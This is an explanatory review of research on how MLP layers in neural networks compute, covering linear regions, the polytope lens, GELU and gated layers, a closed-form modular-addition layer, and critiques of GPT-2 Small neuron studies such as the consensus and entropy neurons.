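where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of n. A layer reaches this maximum only if its hyperplanes are in general position, which in the plane means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. The formula then gives 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2, or seven for three neurons. If the layer has no biases, every hyperplane passes through the origin. The maximum is then 2[C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, d−1)], according to *Weisfeiler and Lehman Go Topological* (2021), or six for three neurons in the plane.

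For a ReLU layer with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small (3,072 neurons and 768 inputs), the maximum number of linear regions has 749 digits. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting a given network's regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

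Stargalla and colleagues also found six different definitions of a region in the literature. In the table's layer, neurons 2 and 3 are both off only on the line x₁ = x₂, which adds two patterns. The layer has six regions if every pattern counts as one, and four if only patterns that cover an area count. For one small two-layer example, they get from three to seven regions, depending on the definition.

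### From splines to the polytope lens

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, connected these regions to splines, which are functions assembled from simple pieces. Fitting a spline is usually awkward because one has to choose both the pieces and the places where they meet. A max-affine spline avoids this by taking the largest of several affine functions:

s(x) = max over r of (a_r · x + b_r)

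The boundaries lie where the largest function changes, so the slopes and offsets determine them. A ReLU neuron is a simple case that outputs the larger of 0 and r_i · x + b_i. Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that many networks, including standard image classifiers, are chains of layers built from such splines. Within each region, a classifier of this kind is a single affine map that compares the image with one template per class, and the templates differ between regions.

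A ReLU MLP layer on its own fits this theory, but a transformer as a whole doesn't, because attention multiplies activations from different token positions together.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) brought the idea into interpretability research in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. A polytope is a flat-sided shape, and each on/off pattern defines one through a set of linear inequalities. They proposed groups of neighbouring polytopes as the unit of meaning, in place of neurons or directions. They argued against directions because a nonlinear network can respond differently to the same direction at different strengths. For example, the image classifier InceptionV1 labelled a picture of a cougar as a cheetah when they scaled up a hidden layer's activations.

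They tested three predictions. The first was that groups of similar on/off patterns have a single meaning. They recorded which GPT-2 Small neurons were on for each token and grouped tokens whose patterns differed in few neurons. The groups included "http" with "https", decimal points in numbers, and terms for groups of patients in medical trials. So on/off patterns retain a good deal of meaning. But a standard factorisation method found 64 directions in one layer, and most of these also had a single meaning, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer polytopes to directions.

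The second prediction was that a network places more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This held in InceptionV1 after correcting for the distance between the activations. The difference was small but highly significant, grew in later layers, and was absent in an untrained network.

The third prediction, that scaling an activation changes the predicted class where boundaries are dense, was only partly right. Boundaries were densest roughly halfway between the activation and zero, but many class changes occurred at large activations, where boundaries were sparse.

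Black and colleagues said they were unsure whether the gains outweighed the drawbacks. Grouping patterns also puts each token in exactly one group, but a token usually has several properties.

Mathematical work on regions has continued. Stargalla and colleagues cite more than a dozen algorithms that list or count the regions, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) includes a review of spline theory and its recent extensions.

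### How many patterns a small transformer uses

The theoretical maximum number of regions matters less than the number that real inputs reach. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) counts the regions reached in a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters. The model takes sequences of three kinds of brackets and outputs the nesting depth and whether the sequence is still valid. Each MLP layer has 64 inputs and 256 ReLU neurons without biases, so it can have at most about 10⁶¹ regions.

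| | First MLP layer | Second MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| Input samples | 220,738 | 220,738 |
| Distinct on/off patterns | 67,313 | 145,834 |
| Samples per pattern, on average | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The exact list of regions for the second layer is thus about two thirds as long as the data, and it is also incomplete. For the average to be as low as 1.5, at least 70,930 patterns must have occurred only once. By a standard statistical estimate (Good–Turing), at least about a third of new samples would then have a pattern that isn't on the list.

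An exact description that writes out the matrix for every region is much longer than the layer itself. Each matrix is 64 × 64, so the second layer's list would contain about 600 million numbers, compared with 32,768 weights in the layer. Computing each matrix from the weights and the on/off pattern avoids the list, but that description is just the original layer, so it is as opaque as the weights.

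The description is long even though McCann's hand-written version of the algorithm needs only 15 neurons. The trained network, which almost always answers correctly, spreads the same job over all 256 neurons in each layer, and small differences between inputs switch some of them on or off. Many of the resulting maps may be nearly the same, since neighbouring regions usually differ by a single neuron's term. A shorter description would have to ignore some of these differences, for example by grouping on/off patterns into readable rules.

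### Smooth and gated layers

GELU and SiLU layers have no linear regions. The formula with D(x) still holds, but the diagonal entries of D(x) are fractions that change continuously with the input. They are Φ(z) for GELU and the sigmoid of z for SiLU.

| Pre-activation z | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| SiLU | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

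In *From Hard to Soft* (2018), Balestriero and Baraniuk interpret these fractions as probabilities. A ReLU neuron picks one of two affine functions, 0 or z. A SiLU neuron averages the two, weighting each by the probability that the input belongs to its region under a particular statistical model. These probabilities are about one half near the boundary between the regions and close to 0 or 1 far from it, where the SiLU neuron behaves almost like a ReLU neuron.

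So a GELU neuron is close to a switch when its pre-activation is above about 3 or below about −3, but not in between. GPT-2 uses GELU, so the layer is not exactly linear within the regions labelled by the on/off patterns that Black and colleagues recorded. W_out D(x) W_in is also no longer the Jacobian, because D(x) changes with x. At z = 1, for example, SiLU's entry in D is 0.73, but its slope is 0.93.

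If a gated layer uses ReLU for its gates, as in the models of Cetin and colleagues, neuron i contributes (g_i · x)(u_i · x) w_i when its gate is on and nothing when it is off. The layer is then exactly quadratic within each region, and the gates alone set the boundaries. A squared ReLU layer is also exactly quadratic within each region. A SwiGLU layer multiplies each quadratic term by the sigmoid of g_i · x, so it has neither linear nor quadratic regions. Most current language models therefore have no exact description of this kind.

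### A layer with a short formula

A layer can be described much more briefly when its neurons' weights follow a regular pattern. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found such a pattern in a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. The model adds two whole numbers a and b modulo 59, returning the remainder after dividing a + b by 59. Its attention is fixed and gives both numbers equal weight, so the MLP has to do the nonlinear computation.

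Earlier studies had established what the MLP receives and produces. The model represents a by cos(ka) and sin(ka) for a few frequencies k, like the position of a clock hand. Averaging the representations of a and b gives

½(cos ka + cos kb) = cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(k(a+b)/2)

and the sines combine in the same way. The MLP thus receives the angle s = k(a+b)/2, and its output contains the doubled angle, 2s = k(a+b). Researchers knew this from running all the inputs through the layer, but not how the neurons double an angle.

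Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency. Apart from a scale factor, neuron i has the pre-activation cos(s + φ_i), where the phase φ_i is fixed for that neuron. The neuron changes the score of each candidate answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φ_i). The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase (R² above 0.99), and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. For one frequency, the average gap between phases is 0.054 radians, which corresponds to about 116 neurons.

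The neurons with frequency k therefore add this much to the score of answer c, where w_i is a weight for neuron i:

Σ_i w_i ReLU(cos(s + φ_i)) cos(kc + 2φ_i)

Now imagine adding neurons until every phase has one. This is the infinite-width step, and it turns the sum into an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − kc) = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. To check the identity, let u = s + φ. The second factor becomes

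cos(2u + kc − 2s) = cos(2u) cos(kc − 2s) − sin(2u) sin(kc − 2s)

ReLU(cos u) is zero unless u lies between −π/2 and π/2, and it has the same value at u and −u, so the sine term cancels. This leaves ⅔ cos(kc − 2s), where ⅔ is the integral of cos(u) cos(2u) over that range. The result is largest when c is the correct answer, a + b modulo 59.

A real layer has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral the way rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose width is the neuron's weight w_i and whose height is the curve's value at φ_i. The approximation works if the neurons can be ordered along a single variable, their weights match the gaps between neighbours, and the curve changes little from one neuron to the next.

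### Why one neuron at a time would miss it

Twelve neurons with evenly spaced phases are enough to see the method work. Take an input with s = 0, for which the correct answer has kc = 0:

| Phase | Activation | Effect on the correct answer per unit of activation | Combined contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° and −30° | 0.87 each | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 60° and −60° | 0.5 each | −0.5 | −0.5 |
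| The other seven | 0 | | 0 |

The total is 1.37. Multiplying it by the rectangle width, π/6, gives 0.72, compared with the exact integral of 0.67.

The two neurons at 60° and −60° lower the score of the correct answer because each most favours an answer a third of the way around the circle from the correct one. Each neuron fires for about half of all inputs and promotes a broad range of answers, many of them wrong. The doubling of the angle depends on how all the neurons' phases relate to each other, which a list of one neuron's top-activating inputs does not show.

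### Bounding the error

Yip and colleagues judge an explanation by how much computation it takes to verify. Checking it by running the layer on every input requires no understanding of the layer. If the integral explains the layer, we should be able to bound the error for all inputs at once, using only the weights.

The proof splits ReLU into two halves, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 half integrates to zero, so the proof bounds the error on the |z|/2 half. The slope of the curve |cos(s + φ)| cos(kc + 2φ) never exceeds 2 in magnitude, so the curve differs from the top of neuron i's rectangle by at most twice the horizontal distance to φ_i. Adding these limits over all rectangles, with an allowance for output phases that are not exactly doubled, gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c.

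| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The percentages are relative to the average size of the integral, so a bound of 100% would be no better than always predicting zero. The proved bounds are below 100%, but they are about ten times the measured errors or more. Yip and colleagues attribute this gap to the uneven spacing of the rectangles. Errors from areas where the rectangles are too dense partly cancel errors from neighboring areas where they are too sparse, and the researchers had no efficient way to calculate by how much.

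The bound also doesn't prove that the model adds correctly, because it covers only part of each answer's score. The integral predicts scores proportional to |cos(k(a−b)/2)| cos(k(a+b−c)), which would make the model unreliable whenever the first factor is close to zero. That formula fits the |z|/2 half of the layer with an R² of 0.99, but the full scores with only 0.86. Without the first factor, the R² for the full scores rises to 0.98. Each neuron also responds weakly to twice its main frequency, and this response favours the correct answer where the first factor is close to zero.

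The same structure appeared in many other training runs. In 100 of 151 models trained from different random starts, every neuron had matching main frequencies on its input and output sides. Those 100 models had 358 combinations of model and frequency, and in 82% of these, every measured error was below 10%.

### Could the same be done for language?

Several features of modular addition made the derivation possible. The task has only 59² = 3,481 inputs, and earlier work had already identified the algorithm. Each neuron is close to a single wave, so the neurons can be ordered by phase, and the resulting integral has a simple closed form.

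Yip and colleagues present their study, which involves no natural language, as the first to compress a nonlinear layer rigorously. They call the approach highly labour-intensive and say practical use would require automated tools. They expect it to suit problems in which waves are already important, such as signal processing. They also think parts of the method could apply to layers without a closed formula, particularly the separation of input directions that matter for the output from those that don't.

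In a language model, the main obstacle is finding the variable that orders the neurons. Neurons that respond to legal terms, closing quotation marks and French verbs have no obvious order along one line, and the sum over them need not approach any simple integral. Even McCann's bracket model, whose task is far simpler than modeling language, has no such formula so far. McCann could say what its MLP layers compute, such as whether a closing bracket matches the one it closes, but the description still included all 256 neurons in each layer.

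## Do neurons act as on/off switches?

Listing every on/off pattern in a layer takes far more space than the weights, but the states of a few neurons might still show most of what we need. Describing neurons as switches ignores how strongly they fire. The weak claim is that knowing which neurons are on tells us something useful about how the layer treats a token. The strong claim is that the model would work about as well if every activation took one of only two values. Most of the evidence comes from two papers on GPT-2 Small, Balogh's *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* and its follow-up, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), and it bears mainly on the weak claim.

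### Binarised activation analysis

In *Discrete Charm*, Balogh ran the analysis on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, one layer at a time:

1. Fit the best linear map to the layer and measure the length of the nonlinear residual for each token.
2. Sort the tokens by that length. The bottom 25% count as linear, those between the 50th and 70th percentiles as barely nonlinear, and the top 5% as highly nonlinear.
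3. Call a neuron "on" if its activation exceeds 0.1 and "off" otherwise.
4. Compare how often each of the 3,072 neurons is on in the different groups, and keep the neurons whose firing rates differ most.
5. Write the states of these neurons as a string of bits for each token, and look for strings that are much more common in one group than in another.

In layer 11, the last layer, Balogh kept the eight neurons that best separated barely nonlinear tokens from linear ones. The pattern with only neuron 2821 on was 41 times as common among the barely nonlinear tokens as among the linear ones, and it occurred on words such as "a", "and" and "is". When neuron 2600 was also on, the words were mostly subject pronouns and auxiliaries, such as "he" and "had", and the pattern was 14 times as common among the barely nonlinear tokens.

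Balogh writes these findings as a program in which the layer applies a "function word correction" if neuron 2821 is on and the other seven are off. The condition comes from the data, but the correction is only a name, because Balogh doesn't examine what the layer adds to the residual stream for those words. A ratio of 41 also doesn't show how many tokens the rule covers.

### The exception neuron and the consensus neurons

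Comparing linear with highly nonlinear tokens gave a more striking result. Neuron 2123 in layer 11 was on for 0.4% of the linear tokens and 80.7% of the highly nonlinear ones. Seven other neurons did the opposite. Neuron 2, for example, went from 99.1% to 26.1%. Balogh calls these seven the consensus neurons and neuron 2123 the exception handler, and sorted all tokens by how many of the seven were on:

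| Consensus neurons on | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 on | Average length of MLP output | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

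For the last column, Balogh set the layer's MLP output to zero at each row's tokens. The fewer consensus neurons are on, the more the model's next prediction depends on this MLP.

Balogh then checked whether other neurons would show the same pattern. Each of 1,000 trials used seven random neurons that were on more than half the time and one that was rarely on. In the real set, the exception neuron's firing rate fell by 94.3 percentage points from the top of the table to the bottom, while the largest fall in any random set was 53.5 points. The change in output length was less unusual, since ten random sets had a larger one. The pattern comes from training, because in a GPT-2 with random weights, neuron 2123 was on about 78% of the time regardless of the other seven, and the output length stayed constant.

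Random sets are a weak comparison, though, because Balogh picked the real neurons out of 3,072 for their large shifts. A stricter control would be to repeat the search on tokens sorted by an unrelated property and measure how steep the resulting pattern is.

Neuron 2123 doesn't seem to control anything. Setting it to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1% in every row, and forcing it on when the consensus neurons were on had no measurable effect. No later layer could have compensated, since layer 11 is the last. Balogh accepts that the neuron doesn't seem to exert control and compares it to a display that shows the result of a vote. The last column of the table doesn't show that the eight neurons control the layer either, because that ablation also removed the other 3,064 neurons.

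### Testing the statistics

Balogh reports that neurons 2123 and 2 are 95.7% mutually exclusive, meaning that only one is on in 95.7% of the tokens where at least one is on, and calls this a "hard IF/ELSE". But neuron 2123 is on for 11.3% of all tokens and neuron 2 for 78.3%. If they were independent, both would be on for 0.113 × 0.783 = 8.8% of tokens and at least one for 80.8%, which gives an exclusivity of 89%. Even a neuron that was on for every token would score 88.7% when paired with neuron 2123. In the random trials, 220 of the 1,000 sets scored above the real set's average.

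The two neurons are still clearly related. They are on together for 18,259 tokens, compared with about 44,200 expected if they were independent. Neuron 2 is on for 78% of tokens overall, but for only 32% of the tokens where neuron 2123 is on. Neuron 2 therefore has a strong tendency to be off when neuron 2123 is on, but under a strict rule the 32% would be 0%.

The claim that on/off states are sufficient is based on a prediction task. A logistic classifier used the eight neurons from the bit strings to identify the quarter of tokens with the largest nonlinear residual. It was right for 79.2% of tokens with on/off states and 78.8% with exact activations. Always predicting "not in the top quarter" would be right for 75%, so the eight neurons remove only about a sixth of the errors. Thresholding loses little accuracy here partly because even the exact activations improve little on that baseline.

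The comparison is also limited evidence. The exact activations determine the on/off states, so they contain at least as much information. Their slightly lower score suggests that a linear classifier extracts this information poorly. A small decision tree using on/off states did a little better, scoring 80.7%, compared with 74.7% for always guessing the most common class.

Activation strength clearly matters for a finer prediction, the length of the MLP's output. With the same eight neurons, exact activations predicted this length much better than on/off states did (R² of 0.36 versus 0.22, as given earlier). This is why Balogh describes the layer as "binary routing of continuous signals" and not as a purely digital circuit.

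We can use the table to test whether the layer has two distinct modes. If the average output length depended only on whether neuron 2123 was on, the first and last rows would imply lengths of about 201 when it is on and 69 when it is off. The average would then be 179 with one consensus neuron on and 144 with two on, but Balogh measured 156 and 126. The output length therefore changes more gradually than a single switch would allow.

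### Twenty-seven named neurons

*Darkness Visible* assigns roles to 27 neurons in layer 11. Seven are the consensus neurons. The other 20 are neurons that Balogh associates with neuron 2123 being strongly active:

| Group | Neurons | Proposed role | Change in perplexity when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5, including 2123 | Push predictions towards function words | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Suppress wrong candidates, repair word fragments | +1.3% |
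| Specialists | 5 | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | −0.3% |
| All three groups | 20 | | +2.1% |

*Discrete Charm* reports that removing the layer's whole MLP raises perplexity by 16.9%, so the 20 neurons account for a small part of what the layer does. Most of the rest is presumably done by the roughly 3,040 neurons that Balogh leaves unnamed and describes as an opaque database behind a readable program.

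The evidence that the Core neurons act as one unit is mixed. For each pair, Balogh divides the number of tokens on which both neurons are on by the number on which at least one is on. The ratios range from 0.91 to 0.998. Two independent neurons, each on 95% of the time, would score 0.90, so the highest-scoring pair is certainly linked, but the lowest-scoring pair is barely above chance.

The labels for the consensus neurons are also unsettled. *Discrete Charm* labels neuron 2 "general punctuation", while *Darkness Visible* describes it as a neuron that tracks whether a clause continues and is inactive at clause boundaries. The label for neuron 2460 changes from "content words" to "relational embedding", based on phrases with prepositions. Balogh assigned the original labels by looking at the tokens that activated each neuron most, and warns that nobody has independently validated them.

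To test whether neuron 2123 detects sentences that need rereading, Balogh wrote or adapted 15 pairs of sentences. One pair was "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched" in place of "struggled". The choice of verb affects whether a reader may at first take "the vet" as its object. If the neuron detected this kind of misreading, its activation at "took" should differ between versions, but the averages were 0.102 and 0.105. With only 15 pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Balogh concludes that the neuron tracks uncertainty about the next word, not grammar.

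### Entropy neurons, a rival account

Other researchers had already studied some of these neurons and reached a different explanation. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the final layer with unusually long write vectors that hardly change which tokens the model favours. It calls them entropy neurons, because activating them makes the model's predictions more or less spread out. (Entropy measures that spread.)

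Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how this happens in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives each possible next token a score. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix maps about a dozen of the vector's 768 directions to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along those directions, which makes the vector longer but has little direct effect on any token's score. Normalisation then shrinks the whole vector, including the part that determines the scores.

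Suppose two candidate tokens have scores of 4 and 2, which gives the first a probability of 88%. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the vector, normalisation halves the scores to 2 and 1, and the first token's probability drops to 73%, though it still ranks above the second.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average in two ways, once letting the normalisation adjust and once holding its scale fixed. Holding the scale fixed hardly changed the effect on the loss for 100 random neurons, but made it much smaller for the entropy neurons. In GPT-2 Small, about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect comes through normalisation.

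Stolfo and colleagues also studied four of Balogh's 27 neurons: 2123 and 2910 from the Core group, and 584 and 2378 from the Differentiators. Their work, which neither of Balogh's papers cites, explains why zeroing the Core neurons changes perplexity by only 0.2% even though they supply 54% of the output length in the exception path. Long write vectors along directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero would produce this result.

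If neuron 2123 has an unusually long write vector, part of the evidence for switching is also weaker. The MLP's output would get longer whenever the neuron is strongly active, even if the other neurons behaved as usual. The rise in output length from 70 to 194 would then partly reflect the length of that vector rather than extra computation in the layer. The perplexity column in Balogh's table doesn't have this problem because it measures the model's predictions.

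An entropy neuron works more like a dial than a switch, because a stronger activation lengthens the residual stream vector more. The clearest case is neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small, whose activation rises when the model reads a passage a second time and becomes very confident in its predictions. Holding the neuron at its average activation from the first reading lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse and confident mistakes less severe, which Stolfo and colleagues call hedging.

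Hedging may also explain why Balogh's measures conflict on whether the MLP is useful when all seven consensus neurons are on. In *Darkness Visible*, the MLP lowers the correct token's probability by an average of 0.020 at those positions, and Balogh suggests that skipping it would improve predictions. But *Discrete Charm* found that removing the MLP there raises perplexity by 10.1%. Even in *Darkness Visible*, the MLP made the correct token the top prediction 7,674 times and removed it from the top only 3,530 times.

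The two averages can move in opposite directions because perplexity rises sharply when the model gives the correct token a very low probability. Suppose the correct token has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01 at two positions without the MLP, and 0.80 and 0.05 with it. The MLP lowers the average probability from 0.455 to 0.425 but improves perplexity from 10.5 to 5. A model that skipped the MLP at these tokens would probably do worse on the measure it was trained on.

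### Do "knowledge neurons" store facts?

In 2022, Dai and colleagues described "knowledge neurons", which seemed to store individual facts in BERT, an older language model. They found these neurons with integrated gradients, a method that scores each neuron by how much the probability of the right answer responds as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value. Balogh applied the method to layer 11 of GPT-2 Small with 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt.

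On average, 7.3 of the 20 were among the 27 named neurons. Chance would give 20 × 27/3,072 = 0.18, so the overlap is about 41 times higher than expected by chance. (*Darkness Visible* gives 36.5 times, apparently a misreading of 7.3/20, which is 36.5%.) The same eight neurons each appeared for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts. If these neurons stored facts, different ones should have appeared for the prompts about Paris and Jupiter.

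Zeroing the 20 neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, and lowered it noticeably for only one prompt. Balogh also copied these neurons' activations from one country's prompt to another's in five cases, and the model never switched to the first country's capital. These results are good evidence that the method doesn't find stored facts in this layer.

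They are weaker evidence that the neurons perform routing. A neuron that affects every prediction, for example by changing the model's confidence, would also score highly on every prompt. Balogh acknowledges that the named neurons have a large influence, so a comparison with equally influential neurons would show less overlap.

Balogh also tested whether the unnamed neurons could supply facts by themselves. Their summed contributions put the right answer among the top ten tokens for 18 of 160 prompts. This worked for phrases with few possible endings, such as "300,000 km per second", but for none of 15 capital cities. However, these neurons are in the last layer, and earlier research that Balogh cites found that MLPs in the middle of a model promote the right answers, so facts could well be stored there. Balogh also did not test BERT, the model in which Dai and colleagues claimed to find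 stored facts.

### Where the papers disagree

The two papers study the same layer of the same model on the same kind of text, but they report quite different numbers:

| | *Discrete Charm* | *Darkness Visible* |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron is "on" if | its activation exceeds 0.1 | its absolute activation exceeds 0.1 |
| Neuron 2123 on | 11.3% of tokens | 70.9% of tokens |
| Neuron 2123 above 1.0 | 6.2% | 11.3% |
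| No consensus neurons on | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| All seven on | 25.9% | 38% |
| Typical tokens with none on | Function words | Paragraph breaks, rare word fragments |
| Layers with a consensus pattern | 0 and 7–11 | 11 |

The absolute value probably explains part of the gap. GELU's output is below −0.1 when the pre-activation is between about −1.5 and −0.25. *Discrete Charm* counts such a neuron as off, while *Darkness Visible* counts it as on.

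But GELU outputs are never below −0.17, so taking the absolute value makes no difference at a threshold of 1.0. The papers should agree at that threshold, but one reports nearly twice the rate of the other. *Darkness Visible* also describes a large group of activations centred near 0.3. These must be positive, so they would also count as "on" in *Discrete Charm*, yet that paper found only 11.3% of activations above 0.1. The papers don't explain the difference.

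The exclusivity also disappears in *Darkness Visible*'s comparison of firing rates. The consensus neurons it lists are on about as often when neuron 2123 is on as they are overall, with ratios of 0.96 to 1.01. The comparison seems to use the lower threshold, so it counts neuron 2123 as on for most tokens and may be too coarse to show the exclusivity.

The papers also disagree about depth. *Discrete Charm* describes single "gateway" neurons in layers 1 to 3, no clear structure in layers 4 to 6, and a consensus pattern that grows from one neuron in layer 7 to seven in layer 11. It counts layer 9 as part of this trend but lists no consensus neurons there. The high exclusivity in layer 7 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the exception neuron there is on for 8% of tokens, so even an always-on neuron would be 92% exclusive with it.

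*Darkness Visible* concludes that only the last layer, layer 11, has a readable structure. It searched every layer automatically for neurons that turn on together, and the highest overlap between any pair outside layer 11 was 0.38. But in layer 11, the same search found a maximum of only 0.12, even though the neurons Balogh already knew about reach 0.998. Because the search missed these known neurons, it can't show that other layers have no similar ones.

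A third, earlier paper, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, seems to contradict both. In it, Balogh found that token features such as part of speech explain at most 1.3% of the variance in when the MLP is needed, while the bit strings in *Discrete Charm* sort tokens neatly by grammar. But the papers measure different things. Balogh measured how much the loss rises in GPT-2 Medium when a linear map replaces the MLP, while *Discrete Charm* measured the length of the nonlinear residual in GPT-2 Small. A long residual needn't affect the loss, especially if it lies along directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Grammar could therefore predict the residual's length without predicting when removing it would raise the loss.

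### Larger models and limited capacity

Balogh reports that the pattern does not replicate cleanly in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large. In layer 11 of GPT-2 Medium, neuron 2123 was on for about 2% of tokens regardless of how many of the other seven neurons were on, and the output length stayed between 25 and 28. In the last layer of GPT-2 Large, neuron 2123 was on slightly more often when more of the seven were on, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-2 Small.

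These tests reused the neuron numbers from GPT-2 Small, but a neuron's number has no meaning in another model. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their read and write vectors, doesn't change the function the layer computes. Testing neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Medium is therefore like testing a random neuron. Layer 11 is also in the middle of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, while *Darkness Visible* predicts such patterns only in the last layer. An appendix to *Discrete Charm* notes that these are different neurons and leaves the search for each model's own exception neuron to later work.

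Balogh nevertheless uses these results to propose a rival explanation, that a layer with only 3,072 neurons may switch sharply because it has too few neurons for anything smoother, and that wider layers may not need to. Switching would then be a side effect of small model size. Balogh suggests testing whether the pattern gets stronger in narrower versions of GPT-2 and whether it returns in larger models after pruning. The tests on larger models so far support neither explanation. No other group appears to have replicated the consensus pattern in any model.

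Entropy neurons, by contrast, which share at least one property with neuron 2123, do occur in larger models, including gated ones. Stolfo and colleagues found them in LLaMA2 7B, where about 80% of their effect again came through normalisation, and in Gemma 2B, where 30–40% did.

### Binary codes in other networks

Evidence from image classifiers counts against the limited-capacity explanation. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept only the sign (positive or not) of each activation in a network's last hidden layer. They then classified each test image by finding the training images with the most similar signs. In large networks, this method was about as accurate as the full network. The accuracy gap shrank as networks became wider and deeper, so the larger networks were more binary.

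They explain the effect of width with a short calculation. Suppose the sign of each of d neurons contributes a small amount m on average in favour of the right class, and its exact strength adds a deviation of typical size s. The contributions from the signs add up to dm, while the deviations partly cancel, so their sum grows only like s√d. Making the layer 100 times as wide therefore makes the signs' total ten times as large relative to that of the deviations. At a depth of one layer, however, m was close to zero, and even 4,096 neurons were not enough for the signs to dominate.

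Göring and colleagues also found that flipping the signs of 20% of activations reduced accuracy to roughly chance. Replacing every activation's size with a random number but keeping its sign left residual networks with 93–95% accuracy. Networks without residual connections lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy with the tanh activation function, but 32 to 36 with ReLU, GELU or SiLU.

These tests are somewhat biased in favour of signs. Flipping turns a GELU activation of 3 into −3, which GELU can never produce, so part of the collapse may come from impossible values. In the test with random sizes, the researchers restored the correct signs at every layer, so the network never had to compute them from the random values. In a plain network, this means the output depends only on the signs in the last hidden layer. The experiment shows that those signs identify the class, but not that the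 network can compute with signs alone. Göring and colleagues leave language models to future work.

The strong claim, that two values per neuron are enough to run the model, needs a different test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) comes closer to one, using transformers in which most weights are zero. The researchers chose two values ℓ and r for each unit, then set its activation to r if it was above their midpoint and to ℓ otherwise. With values of 0 and 2, for example, an activation of 1.3 becomes 2 and one of 0.7 becomes 0. They introduced this rounding gradually during training so the model could adapt. Models with more non-zero weights had larger circuits but tolerated binary activations better, so simpler wiring did not make the units behave more like switches.

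A single threshold doesn't define "on" for gated neurons. As Gerstner and Schütze point out, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the same neuron may add its write vector for one token and subtract it for another. With a threshold of 0.1, the neuron counts as off for the second token, and a threshold on the absolute value doesn't distinguish the two tokens. A switch description of gated neurons therefore needs at least three states. Balogh does not claim that the GPT-2 results extend to gated models.

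Another option is to leave the model's neurons unchanged and train a replacement with binary features, as *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) does. Its method for interpreting features requires activation strengths, which it has to estimate separately.

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested what activation strengths contribute. They trained transcoders on SmolLM2, a family of small language models with gated MLPs, and forced each feature to be either 0 or 1. A language model then described each feature, and they measured how well a model could predict from the description where the feature was active. On average, binary features scored at least as well as ordinary ones at every layer tested. But replacing the MLP with a binary transcoder raised SmolLM2's loss more than replacing it with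 an ordinary one.

The binary version also had more features that were on very often. In one layer, its most frequent feature was on for over half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no feature of the ordinary transcoder was on for more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted the scores by how often each feature was on, the ordinary transcoders scored slightly higher. They suspect that the information usually held in weak activations had moved into these frequent features.

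## Why do neurons respond to unrelated things?

If a neuron responds to several different things, we learn little about a token from knowing that the neuron is on. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

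Such polysemantic neurons have been observed, and the best-known explanation for them is superposition, in which features share neurons because there are more features than neurons. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis and note that polysemantic neurons don't by themselves imply it.

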